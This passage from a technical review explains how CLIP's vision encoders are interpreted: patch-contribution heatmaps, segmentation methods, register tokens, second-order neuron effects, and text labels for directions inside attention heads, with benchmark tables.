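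The weak roles of heads in Swin and MaxViT may be related to their restricted attention. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared vision transformers with full attention, where every patch can attend to every other, to versions where patches attend only within windows. With full attention, some heads attended mainly to foreground objects and others to the background, across many kinds of scene. With windows, the heads' attention maps looked alike and showed the grid of window borders. This evidence covers only where the heads attend, not what they output.

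Specialised heads also occur in models that generate text. *Head Pursuit* (2025) examined LLaVA, a language model that receives image tokens from a vision encoder. For each of several image classification datasets, it selected the 16 or 32 language-model heads whose outputs at the image tokens its method could best explain. Intervening on these heads disrupted classification. A control with the same number of random heads from the same layers ruled out the choice of layers as the sole cause. Datasets with related subjects tended to share heads.

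## What each image patch contributes

Summing the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ over layers and heads gives one vector for each image position. Gandelsman and colleagues compared these vectors with text to make heatmaps of how much each part of an image adds to a caption's score. They then tested whether the hottest areas coincide with the object the caption names.

### From a sum to a heatmap

The total contribution of position i is $c_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{i,l,h}$, and its heat for a text with vector t is the dot product $c_i \cdot t$. The heatmaps leave out the class token's position because replacing its contribution with its average lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.38%.

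Some positions have high heat for almost any text. To correct for this, Gandelsman and colleagues made a heatmap for every ImageNet class name, averaged these heatmaps and subtracted the average. Because the dot product is linear, this amounts to comparing each position with the difference between the text's vector and the average class vector $\bar t$:

$$c_i\cdot t-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_i\cdot t_k = c_i\cdot(t-\bar t),$$

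where $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the vectors of the K class names. The subtraction removes whatever a position adds to all class names alike.

In the earlier example of a dog on a beach, patch 1 contributed (0.6, 0.1) and patch 2 contributed (0.2, 0.7). Their heats for "dog" are 0.6 and 0.2, and their average heats over the two class names, "dog" and "beach", are 0.35 and 0.45. Subtracting each patch's average from its "dog" heat leaves 0.25 for patch 1 and −0.25 for patch 2. A threshold at zero then turns the heatmap into a segmentation, with patch 1 marked as dog and patch 2 as background.

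### Locating a known object

The test used ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people have marked the object's area. Each method received the object's name and had to separate the object from the background.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a method labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Mean IoU, or mIoU, averages IoU over the categories, here object and background. If an object fills 30% of a picture, a method that marks everything as background gets 70% pixel accuracy but only 35% mIoU, because its IoU is 70% for the background and zero for the object.

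| Method | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 |
| GradCAM (uses gradients) | 70.27 | 44.50 |
| Chefer et al. (2021) (traces relevance back through the layers) | 69.21 | 47.47 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 |

Raw attention weights do not depend on the text. The patch contributions also take into account each head's output and how well it matches the text, which raised mIoU by almost 11 points over raw attention.

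Every method received the correct name, so the test measures whether the heatmap highlights the right object, not whether CLIP can identify and locate objects on its own.

### One head, one text, one region

Leaving the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ unsummed gives a separate heatmap for each head. For a given image and head, Gandelsman and colleagues drew a heatmap for each of two of the head's TextSpan labels, the one that best matched the head's output and the one that matched it least.

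Head 13 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14 is a location head. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the head's best-matching label was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to that label's direction. In another example, the patches with triangles contributed most to a direction labelled "isosceles triangle".

TextSpan chooses each head's label using only the head's total output, without information about positions, so a match between label and region is independent evidence for the label. However, these are selected examples, and Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure how often label and region match.

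### Late tokens are not image locations

The main objection to these heatmaps, also raised by Balasubramanian and colleagues, is that each contribution is indexed by a token in the component's input, not by a patch of the original image. Earlier attention layers may have copied information about a dog into a token that started as a patch of sky. If a late head attends to that token, the heatmap shows the dog's contribution in the sky.

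Patch contributions mostly keep their link to a place in the image. *TraceCLIP* tested this on photographs from COCO, a dataset with boxes drawn around the objects. For each object, it found the patch whose contribution in the last layer best matched the object's category name. This patch lay inside the object's box 65.7% of the time in ViT-B/16 and 68.9% of the time in ViT-L/14.

The patch tokens' own final vectors did far worse, scoring 19.9% and 14.0%. On average, they matched the category name slightly better outside the box than inside it. CLIP isn't trained to make these vectors match text, because the loss depends only on the class token and no later layer uses the patch tokens' final state.

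*TraceCLIP* also located the step where the match gets lost. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the output of the attention step peaked inside the box 48.9% of the time. After the layer added this output to the residual stream, the figure fell to 19.2%. The sum still contains the useful information, but everything the token has accumulated in earlier layers obscures it.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, measured how distinct the patch tokens remain from layer to layer. They used the cosine similarity between pairs of patch tokens to predict whether both patches showed the same category. The predictions improved through the early layers, then got much worse near the end, over the two layers before the last in ViT-B/16 and over about seven layers in ViT-L/14. The tokens' match with text hardly improved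 over the same layers. In ViT-L/14, this decline covers the late layers that supply most of the direct contributions.

### Segmentation without training in 2025 and 2026

Full segmentation is harder than the ImageNet test because the model has to choose one of up to 171 categories for every pixel. Researchers usually report the average mIoU over eight benchmarks. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceptual Anchoring* that comparing CLIP's final patch tokens with the category names gives an average of only 14.1.

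Many methods improve on this by changing how patches exchange information in the last attention layer. Attention normally compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from all tokens, which tends to make patches gather information from whatever stands out in the image. Comparing queries with queries instead makes each patch gather information from patches similar to itself. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised mIoU on the Pascal VOC benchmark from 13.35 to 33.21.

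Ordinary attention weights are never zero, so every patch takes in a little of every other patch. Their own change replaces the usual formula with one that sets small weights to exactly zero. This raised mIoU from 13.35 to 23.25 with ordinary attention, and from 33.21 to 42.58 with query-query attention. A third variant, which compares the tokens' "value" vectors, already focused on the right patches, and the change lowered its score from 45.27 to 42.52. The change therefore helped where attention had spread onto other categories, which is what we would expect if mixing causes the errors.

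Patch contributions alone do not give good segmentations. On five benchmarks, *TraceCLIP* obtained an average mIoU of 25.6 from the last layer's contributions, against 11.9 from the final patch tokens. But the last layer's value vectors, without the class token's attention weights, reached 26.3 in a separate comparison. The weights help find an object's most typical patch, but they don't seem to help label every patch. The full method scored 39.8. It uses the contributions to estimate the borders between objects, then reduces the exchange of information across them.

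Other methods use a second model to work out which patches belong together, because CLIP's patch tokens are semantically correct but spatially blurred (*MAVISEG*, 2026). In *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) took this information from the attention weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Adding these weights raised their average on four benchmarks from 19.6 to 40.8. CorrCLIP (2025) uses the segmentation model SAM and a self-supervised image encoder. Ma and colleagues raised its average from 51.0 to 51.9 by blending each category's text vector with the image patches that matched it most clearly.

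The next table also includes LHT-CLIP, RF-CLIP, and the method of Zhou and colleagues. RF-CLIP comes from *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025). All the results are for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Other models used | Average mIoU, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | None | 14.1 |
| *TraceCLIP* (2026) | None | about 41 |
| LHT-CLIP (2025) | None | 42.8 |
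| RF-CLIP (2025) | None | 44.2 |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Stable Diffusion | 46.9 |
| CorrCLIP as modified by Ma and colleagues (2026) | SAM and a self-supervised encoder | 51.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the papers' set-ups differ. Even the score of unmodified CLIP ranges from 11.6 to 14.1. Still, *TraceCLIP* reports gains over the best earlier training-free methods but omits LHT-CLIP and RF-CLIP from its comparison, which both have higher averages.

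### Patches that hold information about the whole image

A few patch tokens lose most of their local content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) studied these tokens mainly in DINOv2, where they made up about 2% of all tokens and had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. They appeared mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

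A linear probe could identify a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from normal tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from these high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft models, a probe given a single high-norm token was 79.1% accurate, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. Registers also removed the same kind of tokens from OpenCLIP.

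Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. This allowed them to add a register without retraining:

1. Find the neurons with the highest average activation at the high-norm positions.
2. Add an empty token to the input.
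3. While the model runs, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to the added token.
4. Set the neuron's activation to zero at all other positions.

The high norms moved to the added token, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. Setting the activations to zero everywhere, without adding a token to hold them, lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore depends on the high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be at any particular place in the image.

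Jiang and colleagues also moved the high norms onto patches that showed misleading written words. The share of images that CLIP misclassified because of the words fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as when the researchers covered the words in the image. This is direct evidence that a token loses its patch's content when it becomes a high-norm token.

These tokens can distort heatmaps because the class token attends to them strongly, which enlarges their contributions. In a photograph of a dog, a token from a blank wall may encode that the image shows a dog, and the heatmap for "dog" then highlights the wall. Subtracting the average heatmap doesn't correct this, because it removes only what the position adds to every class name.

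Jiang and colleagues measured the distortion in attention maps on the same 4,276 ImageNet photographs. With the added register, OpenCLIP's mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but its pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. These scores are not comparable with those of Gandelsman and colleagues, whose raw attention maps already reached an mIoU of 43.83. Jiang and colleagues did not test how much a register would improve heatmaps of patch contributions.

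Zhou and colleagues question how much information about the image CLIP's high-norm tokens hold. They found that these tokens are nearly identical across positions, layers and images, with cosine similarities above 0.98, and suggest that the tokens mainly act as a constant offset. A probe could still find image information in them, because it can pick up small differences between vectors that share a large constant part. Either way, these tokens are a problem for heatmaps, because their content doesn't describe what is at their position.

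Removing high-norm tokens has a small effect on full segmentation. Zhou and colleagues replaced each one with the average of its neighbours just before the last layer and raised mIoU on four benchmarks from 27.5 to 28.0. Darcet and colleagues trained a linear segmenter on OpenCLIP's patch tokens and got an mIoU of 26.6 without registers and 26.7 with them. Most of CLIP's difficulty with segmentation must therefore come from ordinary patch tokens.

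## Neurons that act through later attention heads

Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's image encoder by only one to three percentage points. Yet most of the encoder's units are in the MLPs. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small version, has 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads. If the neurons matter, they must act through later components, such as the attention heads that take their output as input.

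In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) calculated how much each neuron contributes through later attention heads. A simpler test is to ablate a neuron, run the rest of the network and measure how the output changes. They call this change the neuron's indirect effect, and argue that it understates what the neuron does because other units compensate.

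### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and most of the evidence for it comes from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a clear case in which a model has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. It scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other. Removing the three heads that normally supply the name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

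In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement. A later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model self-repaired even though it was trained without dropout (switching off random units during training), which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

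Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units that seem to compensate for a damaged component were already active before the damage, rather than switching on in response to it. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the signal of one or two key neurons step by step instead of deleting it. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in proportion to the weakening, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons' signal. They already did so in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition.

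Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a similar effect in an image model that combines attention with another kind of layer. When they removed its six attention layers one at a time, the separate drops in accuracy added up to about 3 points, but removing all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. Disturbances of the same size with scrambled content lowered it by 7.8 points, so the size of the disturbance explains only part of the damage. Testing layers one at a time therefore misses much of what they do as a group.

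### Deriving the second-order effect

The second-order effect avoids the problem because nothing in the network has to change. Gandelsman and colleagues follow one neuron's output through the intact model:

1. Neuron n in layer l reads token i and produces a number, its activation $p_i^{l,n}$.
2. It adds $p_i^{l,n}\,w^{l,n}$ to that token's residual stream. The vector $w^{l,n}$ is the same for every token and image.
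3. Head h in a later layer l′ reads the token, multiplies it by the value-output matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and by the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}$, and adds the result to the class token.
4. The matrix P carries the class token into the joint space.

Steps 2 to 4 are linear once the attention weights are known, so the neuron's share passes through them separately from everything else in the token. Summing over later layers, heads and tokens gives

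$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image: how active the neuron is at a token, times how much the later head attends to that token. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the model's weights. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which Gandelsman and colleagues handle as they did in the direct decomposition.)

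In the earlier example of a dog on a beach, head B read the sand patch and wrote 0.6 under "beach". Suppose a sand neuron has an activation of 2 at that patch, head B gives the patch an attention weight of 0.5, and the fixed vector for this neuron and head is (0, 0.4). The neuron's effect through head B is 2 × 0.5 × (0, 0.4) = (0, 0.4). The neuron therefore accounts for two-thirds of the 0.6 that the direct decomposition attributes to head B.

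The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses neurons that work by changing where later heads attend. For example, when Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens by editing the neurons that create them, the class token's attention moved too. Editing random neurons had little effect. The formula also leaves out a neuron's effects through later MLPs.

### What the effects look like in ViT-B/32

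Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images, then measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy fell most for layers 8, 9 and 10 (numbered 0 to 11). These come just before or among attention layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects. In the larger ViT-L/14, the biggest loss from any one layer was smaller, and the losses were spread over more layers.

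The researchers conclude that a typical neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each neuron's effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was largest. It dropped significantly when they did this only on the 100 images where the effect was largest.

When a neuron has an effect, it pushes the image vector in roughly the same direction each time. A neuron in layer 9 acts through the 24 heads of the last two layers, each with its own fixed vector, so its effects could have spread over 24 directions. But when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with an average plus a varying amount of a single direction, accuracy barely fell. For layer 9, that direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects. The remaining variance apparently had little influence on classification.

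| Layer 9 of ViT-B/32 | Accuracy after ablating the effects (%) | Variance explained by one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effects | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Second-order effects | 29.6 | 48.2 |

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair. They ablated all the neurons in layer 9 at once, so any repair must have happened in later layers. But some of the 23-point difference may instead come from what each ablation removes. The indirect ablation holds the neurons' activations constant and lets the attention weights vary with the image. The second-order ablation averages the product of the activations and the attention weights, so it also removes the information in the attention weights.

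### Describing a neuron in words

Because a neuron's direction lies in the joint space, a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it. Gandelsman and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, which first picks the text that best matches the direction. It then repeatedly adds the text that best matches the part of the direction that the sum doesn't yet capture, readjusting all the weights each time. Unlike TextSpan's labels, these texts have signed weights, and a negative weight means that the neuron's direction includes the opposite of the text's direction.

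The candidates were either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions by ChatGPT. The texts below all have positive weights.

| Neuron in layer 9 | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service" | "snowy", "frost", "advent" |
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Close-up photo of a melting popsicle" | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" |
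| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cabriolet" |

Replacing the directions with these sums, using 128 texts per neuron, brought accuracy close to that of the intact model. As with TextSpan's 60 texts per head, this is weak evidence that the words are right, because 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands can approximate almost any direction in a space of 512 dimensions. The images on which a neuron had its largest effects are better evidence, because they showed the things its top texts named.

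*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it helps to label neurons by their effect on the output. Most methods label a neuron using only the images that activate it strongly, but a strongly activated neuron may not push the prediction towards what those images show, and even a negative activation can favour a concept. The second-order method avoids this problem but works only for CLIP. Shi, Yang and colleagues train a map from a model's internal activations to CLIP's space, so they can also apply their method to other image models and to the features of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to separate mixed signals).

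### Neurons that serve several concepts

Neuron 2914 has positive weights for both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has large effects also include both boats and cars. The top 50 images for each neuron show further concepts that its first four texts don't mention. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These overlaps can cause CLIP to misclassify images, because an object that shares neurons with the wrong category can raise that category's score.

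Text-generating models have polysemantic neurons too. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. But it also shows a neuron that responds only to aeroplanes and airports, in both pictures and text.

### Finding objects with neurons

A neuron's activations form a map of the image, with one value per patch. To locate a named object, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the name's text vector. They averaged these neurons' maps, rescaled the result from 0 to 1 and marked everything above 0.5 as the object.

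On the ImageNet-segmentation photographs, this gave a pixel accuracy of 78.1% and an mIoU of 59.0. Heatmaps from direct patch contributions did slightly worse with the same encoder, at 76.5% and 58.1, and raw attention weights reached 69.6% and 49.8. In the published examples, the neuron maps cover more of the object, while the direct contributions highlight its most distinctive parts, possibly because the neuron maps don't depend on how much the class token attends to each patch.

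### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet-based CLIP

CLIP also comes with older image encoders called ResNets, which process images with small sliding filters. Researchers studied the neurons in these encoders before any others in CLIP. In 2021, OpenAI looked at the images that activated each neuron most, generated artificial images to activate it further, and found most neurons readily interpretable. An interpretable neuron can still have several meanings. *CoE* (2025) found the concepts in a CLIP ResNet more mixed than those in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but it used ImageNet photographs for both, which may have put CLIP at a disadvantage.

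A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then sets all negative values to zero. This non-linear step prevents anyone from writing the final vector as a sum over layers. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore split only the end of the network, where a single attention layer combines the last block's outputs into the image vector. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

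$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h},$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position i, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's value-output matrix that belongs to this neuron.

The formula explains why pairs are easier to label. The bracket is a single number and the row is a fixed vector, so a pair's contribution always lies along one direction. A neuron's total contribution mixes 48 such directions in the model they used, one per head, and a head's mixes 3,072, one per neuron. Bu and Gandelsman present the single direction per pair as an experimental finding, but it follows from the algebra. Their experiment is more informative about neurons, which lose accuracy when reduced to one direction:

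| Contributions rebuilt from | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.7 |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0 |

Only some of the 147,456 neuron-head pairs matter much. Keeping the most important 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about 5 points. When only 10% were kept, choosing the best pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than choosing the best neurons. Both selections keep about 14,700 pairs, so the advantage comes from being able to keep a neuron's path through one head while dropping its paths through others.

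Some neuron-head pairs represent a narrower concept than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 has large effects on pictures of butterflies, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Combined with head 21, it has its largest effects on pictures of butterfly clothing. The top words for head 21 alone are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no apparent connection to butterflies or clothing.

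The automatic label for the pair is "butterfly", which leaves out clothing. Bu and Gandelsman had to find the narrower concepts from images, by having ChatGPT compare the top images for a pair with those for its neuron. They found several narrower concepts in each of the six neurons they examined this way, but they had chosen all six from neurons that matched some English word unusually well.

Pairs can still be polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar the top ten images were for each neuron and each pair, and found that far more pairs than neurons had closely similar images. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the higher count doesn't show that a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical neuron.

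For segmentation, Bu and Gandelsman took the 20,000 neuron-head pairs closest to a category name. For each pair, they multiplied the neuron's activation map by a map of how well the head's contribution from each patch matched the name. On the PASCAL Context benchmark, this gave an mIoU of 26.2, compared with 24.7 from the heads' maps alone and 16.5 from the neurons' maps alone. MaskCLIP, an earlier method, scored 22.8 on the same encoder. Using only the closest 100 pairs lowered the score to 20.0, so even pairs that match the name weakly help locate the object. The best method for transformer-based CLIP in their comparison reached 40.1, but they point out that such methods also use the intermediate layers, which their decomposition of a ResNet can't access.

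## Directions inside a single attention head

A TextSpan label describes a whole head, but a head in ViT-L/14 can write in about 64 independent directions. The colour head might use one direction for red, another for green, and others for things unrelated to colour. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) finds individual directions from a head's outputs on images. Gentile and colleagues find them from the head's weights.

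### Principal components of a head's output

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a head's outputs for many images, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Basile and colleagues applied PCA to every head of five large image encoders, including those of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, using 80,000 ImageNet photographs.

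One component accounted for about half of a head's variance in the first layers but only about 10% in the last layers, where it took many more components to cover 99% of the variance.

PCA works only with straight directions. It finds two components for points on a circle, although a single number, the angle, is enough to locate each point. TwoNN also works for curved shapes, because it estimates the number of independent variables from the distances between neighbouring points. The TwoNN estimate rose through the first half of the network and then fell, while the PCA count kept rising. The outputs of late heads therefore lie on increasingly curved surfaces with few dimensions. TextSpan also uses only straight directions, and it labels the heads in the last four layers, where the curvature is high.

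Basile and colleagues matched a head's first component alone with texts and compared the results with TextSpan's labels to see how much of the head's theme lies in that component. For head 8 of layer 22, which TextSpan associates with letters, the two lists were almost the same. For other heads they differed substantially, so the theme must be spread over several components. In the letter head's outputs at the patch tokens, however, the first component matched texts such as "vast natural landscape", and letters appeared only in the second.

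### Head roles on 14 datasets

A head's components depend on the images used to compute them, so a theme found on ImageNet might not hold on other datasets. Basile and colleagues compared each head's ImageNet components with its components on 14 other datasets, including sketches, satellite images, handwritten digits and random pixels.

Their measure finds the most similar pair of components, one from each dataset, then the most similar pair among the rest, and so on. Each component has a weight that reflects how much the head's output varies along it. If $s_n$ is the cosine similarity of the nth pair multiplied by both weights, and $w_n$ and $w'_n$ are the nth weights in the two sets, then

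$$\text{sim}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}}.$$

Heads in the early layers had almost the same components on every dataset. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. One was head 10 of layer 23, whose TextSpan labels mention both groups of people and written numbers. It stood out on a dataset of handwritten digits and on one of photographed house numbers, so it evidently responds to numerals and not only to quantities. The colour head in layer 22 had very different components for ImageNet photographs and for greyscale sketches of the same categories, as its label suggests.

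A head can have high similarity without being specialised for a dataset's content. Head 1 of layer 23 also stood out on both digit datasets, but it stood out on random pixels too.

### Keeping 5% of the heads

If heads have stable roles, a few of them might be enough for a given task. Basile and colleagues kept the direct contributions of 5% of the heads, about 19 of the 384 in a large encoder, and deleted everything else, including the MLPs. They chose the heads by how well each one alone classified labelled images. On OpenCLIP-L, the selected heads averaged 0.73 accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 0.70 for the whole model and 0.33 for randomly chosen heads. Choosing the heads with only the class names and unlabelled images also gave 0.73.

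| Encoder | Random 5% of heads | Best 5% of heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BLIP-L (a related vision-language model) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| CLIP-L | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| CLIP-B | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The gain on OpenCLIP-L comes from one dataset, handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.85. Over the other nine datasets, the selected heads and the whole model both averaged 0.71, and the selected heads did slightly worse on six. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads can do about as well as the whole model, but not that the other heads generally reduce accuracy.

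*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that heads are natural units. It measured whether contributions to a classification are concentrated in a few heads of a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer, and compared the heads with random groups of the same coordinates. Contributions were only slightly more concentrated across the real heads than across the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. However, this result doesn't rule out that each head has a theme, because 12 heads with themes could still contribute equally.

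### Reweighting the components

Basile and colleagues next allowed each head to contribute more or less, instead of only keeping or deleting it. One learned weight per head raised OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy to 0.84. Their main method, ResiDual, learns a weight for each principal component:

$$\text{RD}(x)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big((x-\mu)\cdot\varphi_k\big)\,\varphi_k.$$

Here x is the output of a head or MLP, μ is its average on ImageNet, φₖ is its kth principal component and λₖ is the learned weight. If one component separates summer from winter and another separates light from dark, a weight of 0 on the first removes the seasonal information and a weight of 2 on the second doubles the contribution of brightness. Training changes only the weights and keeps the components computed on ImageNet.

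OpenCLIP-L has 64 weights for each of its 384 heads and 768 for each of its 24 MLPs, which makes about 43,000.

| What training adjusts in OpenCLIP-L | Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.70 |
| One weight per head | 384 | 0.84 |
| One weight per component of the final image vector | 768 | 0.84 |
| One weight per main component of each head | 13,200 | 0.91 |
| One weight per component of each head and MLP | 43,000 | 0.92 |
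| A full linear map of the final image vector | 590,000 | 0.91 |

Every row except the first uses labelled training images from each dataset, so comparing 0.92 with the untrained model's 0.70 would be misleading. The full linear map is a fairer comparison, and ResiDual does about as well with a fourteenth of the parameters. On the smaller OpenCLIP-B, the linear map does slightly better, at 0.89 against 0.88.

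ResiDual did clearly better than the linear map on house numbers, scoring 0.86 against 0.75. The linear map acts on the final vector, so it must treat a direction the same way whichever head wrote it. If two heads write opposite amounts along the same direction, their contributions cancel, and no map of the sum can recover them. ResiDual uses separate weights for each head, so it can strengthen one and weaken the other.

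Components also gave higher accuracy than whole heads (0.91 versus 0.84), which suggests that a single head contains both useful and unhelpful information. But the components had about 34 times as many weights, and more weights alone can improve the fit. A test with the same number of weights on arbitrary directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Directions from the weights alone

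PCA can find only what the images contain. If no picture contains letters, a direction for letters will not appear. Gentile and colleagues avoid this by working with the value-output matrix, which fixes what a head writes given what it reads. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple operations:

$$W_{VO}\,z=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot z)\,v_k.$$

The vector $u_k$ is a reading direction, and its dot product with the token $z$ measures how much of that direction the token contains. The head multiplies this number by the strength $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along the writing direction $v_k$. If the dot product is 2 and the strength is 3, the head writes $6v_k$, multiplied by its attention weight for the token. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the writing directions.

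If a head's inputs varied equally in all directions, its writing directions would be the principal components of its output in the residual stream. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, so PCA and the decomposition can give different results. PCA describes the head's output on a particular set of images, while the decomposition shows what the head could write. A strong writing direction may matter little if few images contain what the head must read to write along it.

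### Matching directions with words

Gentile and colleagues describe each writing direction as a positive mixture of concepts from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million words and phrases. Simply listing the most similar concepts can miss part of the meaning. For a direction that means "a red apple", such a list might contain only words for red. Their algorithm, COMP, therefore builds up a mixture by orthogonal matching pursuit, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for neurons, but allows only positive weights. It also uses a new rule to choose each concept after the first, picking the concept γ with the highest score:

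$$\text{score}(\gamma)=r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma_j,$$

where r is the residual, the part of the direction that the mixture doesn't yet capture, and S is the set of concepts already picked. The first term rewards accuracy, because it is high when the concept matches what the mixture still lacks. The second rewards coherence, because it is high when the concept resembles those already in the mixture.

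Suppose "scarlet" is already in the mixture. "Telephone" has a dot product of 0.30 with the residual and 0.10 with "scarlet". For "pink red", the dot products are 0.25 and 0.60. With λ = 0, the algorithm picks "telephone". With λ = 0.3, "telephone" scores 0.33 and "pink red" scores 0.43, so the algorithm picks "pink red".

These are the strongest writing directions of three heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, with λ = 0.3 and five concepts each:

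| Head | Apparent meaning | Some of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8 | Red | "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | Winter | "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" |
| Layer 20, head 4 | Two of something | "two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" |

Basile and colleagues also linked head 7 of layer 22 to the seasons. They used the head's outputs and a different list of texts, so the agreement is good evidence that the head really has this theme.

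Gentile and colleagues find the directions without using any data. They call their method data-free, but to correct for the modality gap, they subtract an average image vector computed from CC12M, a large collection of captioned images.

COMP was compared with two simpler methods. Listing the concepts most similar to each direction gave coherent lists that reproduced the directions poorly. Using only the accuracy term reproduced the directions well but gave mixed lists. COMP reproduced them almost as well as the second method, and its lists were more coherent. Even 50 concepts did not fully reproduce every direction, but replacing the last layer's directions with their concept mixtures barely changed zero-shot accuracy.

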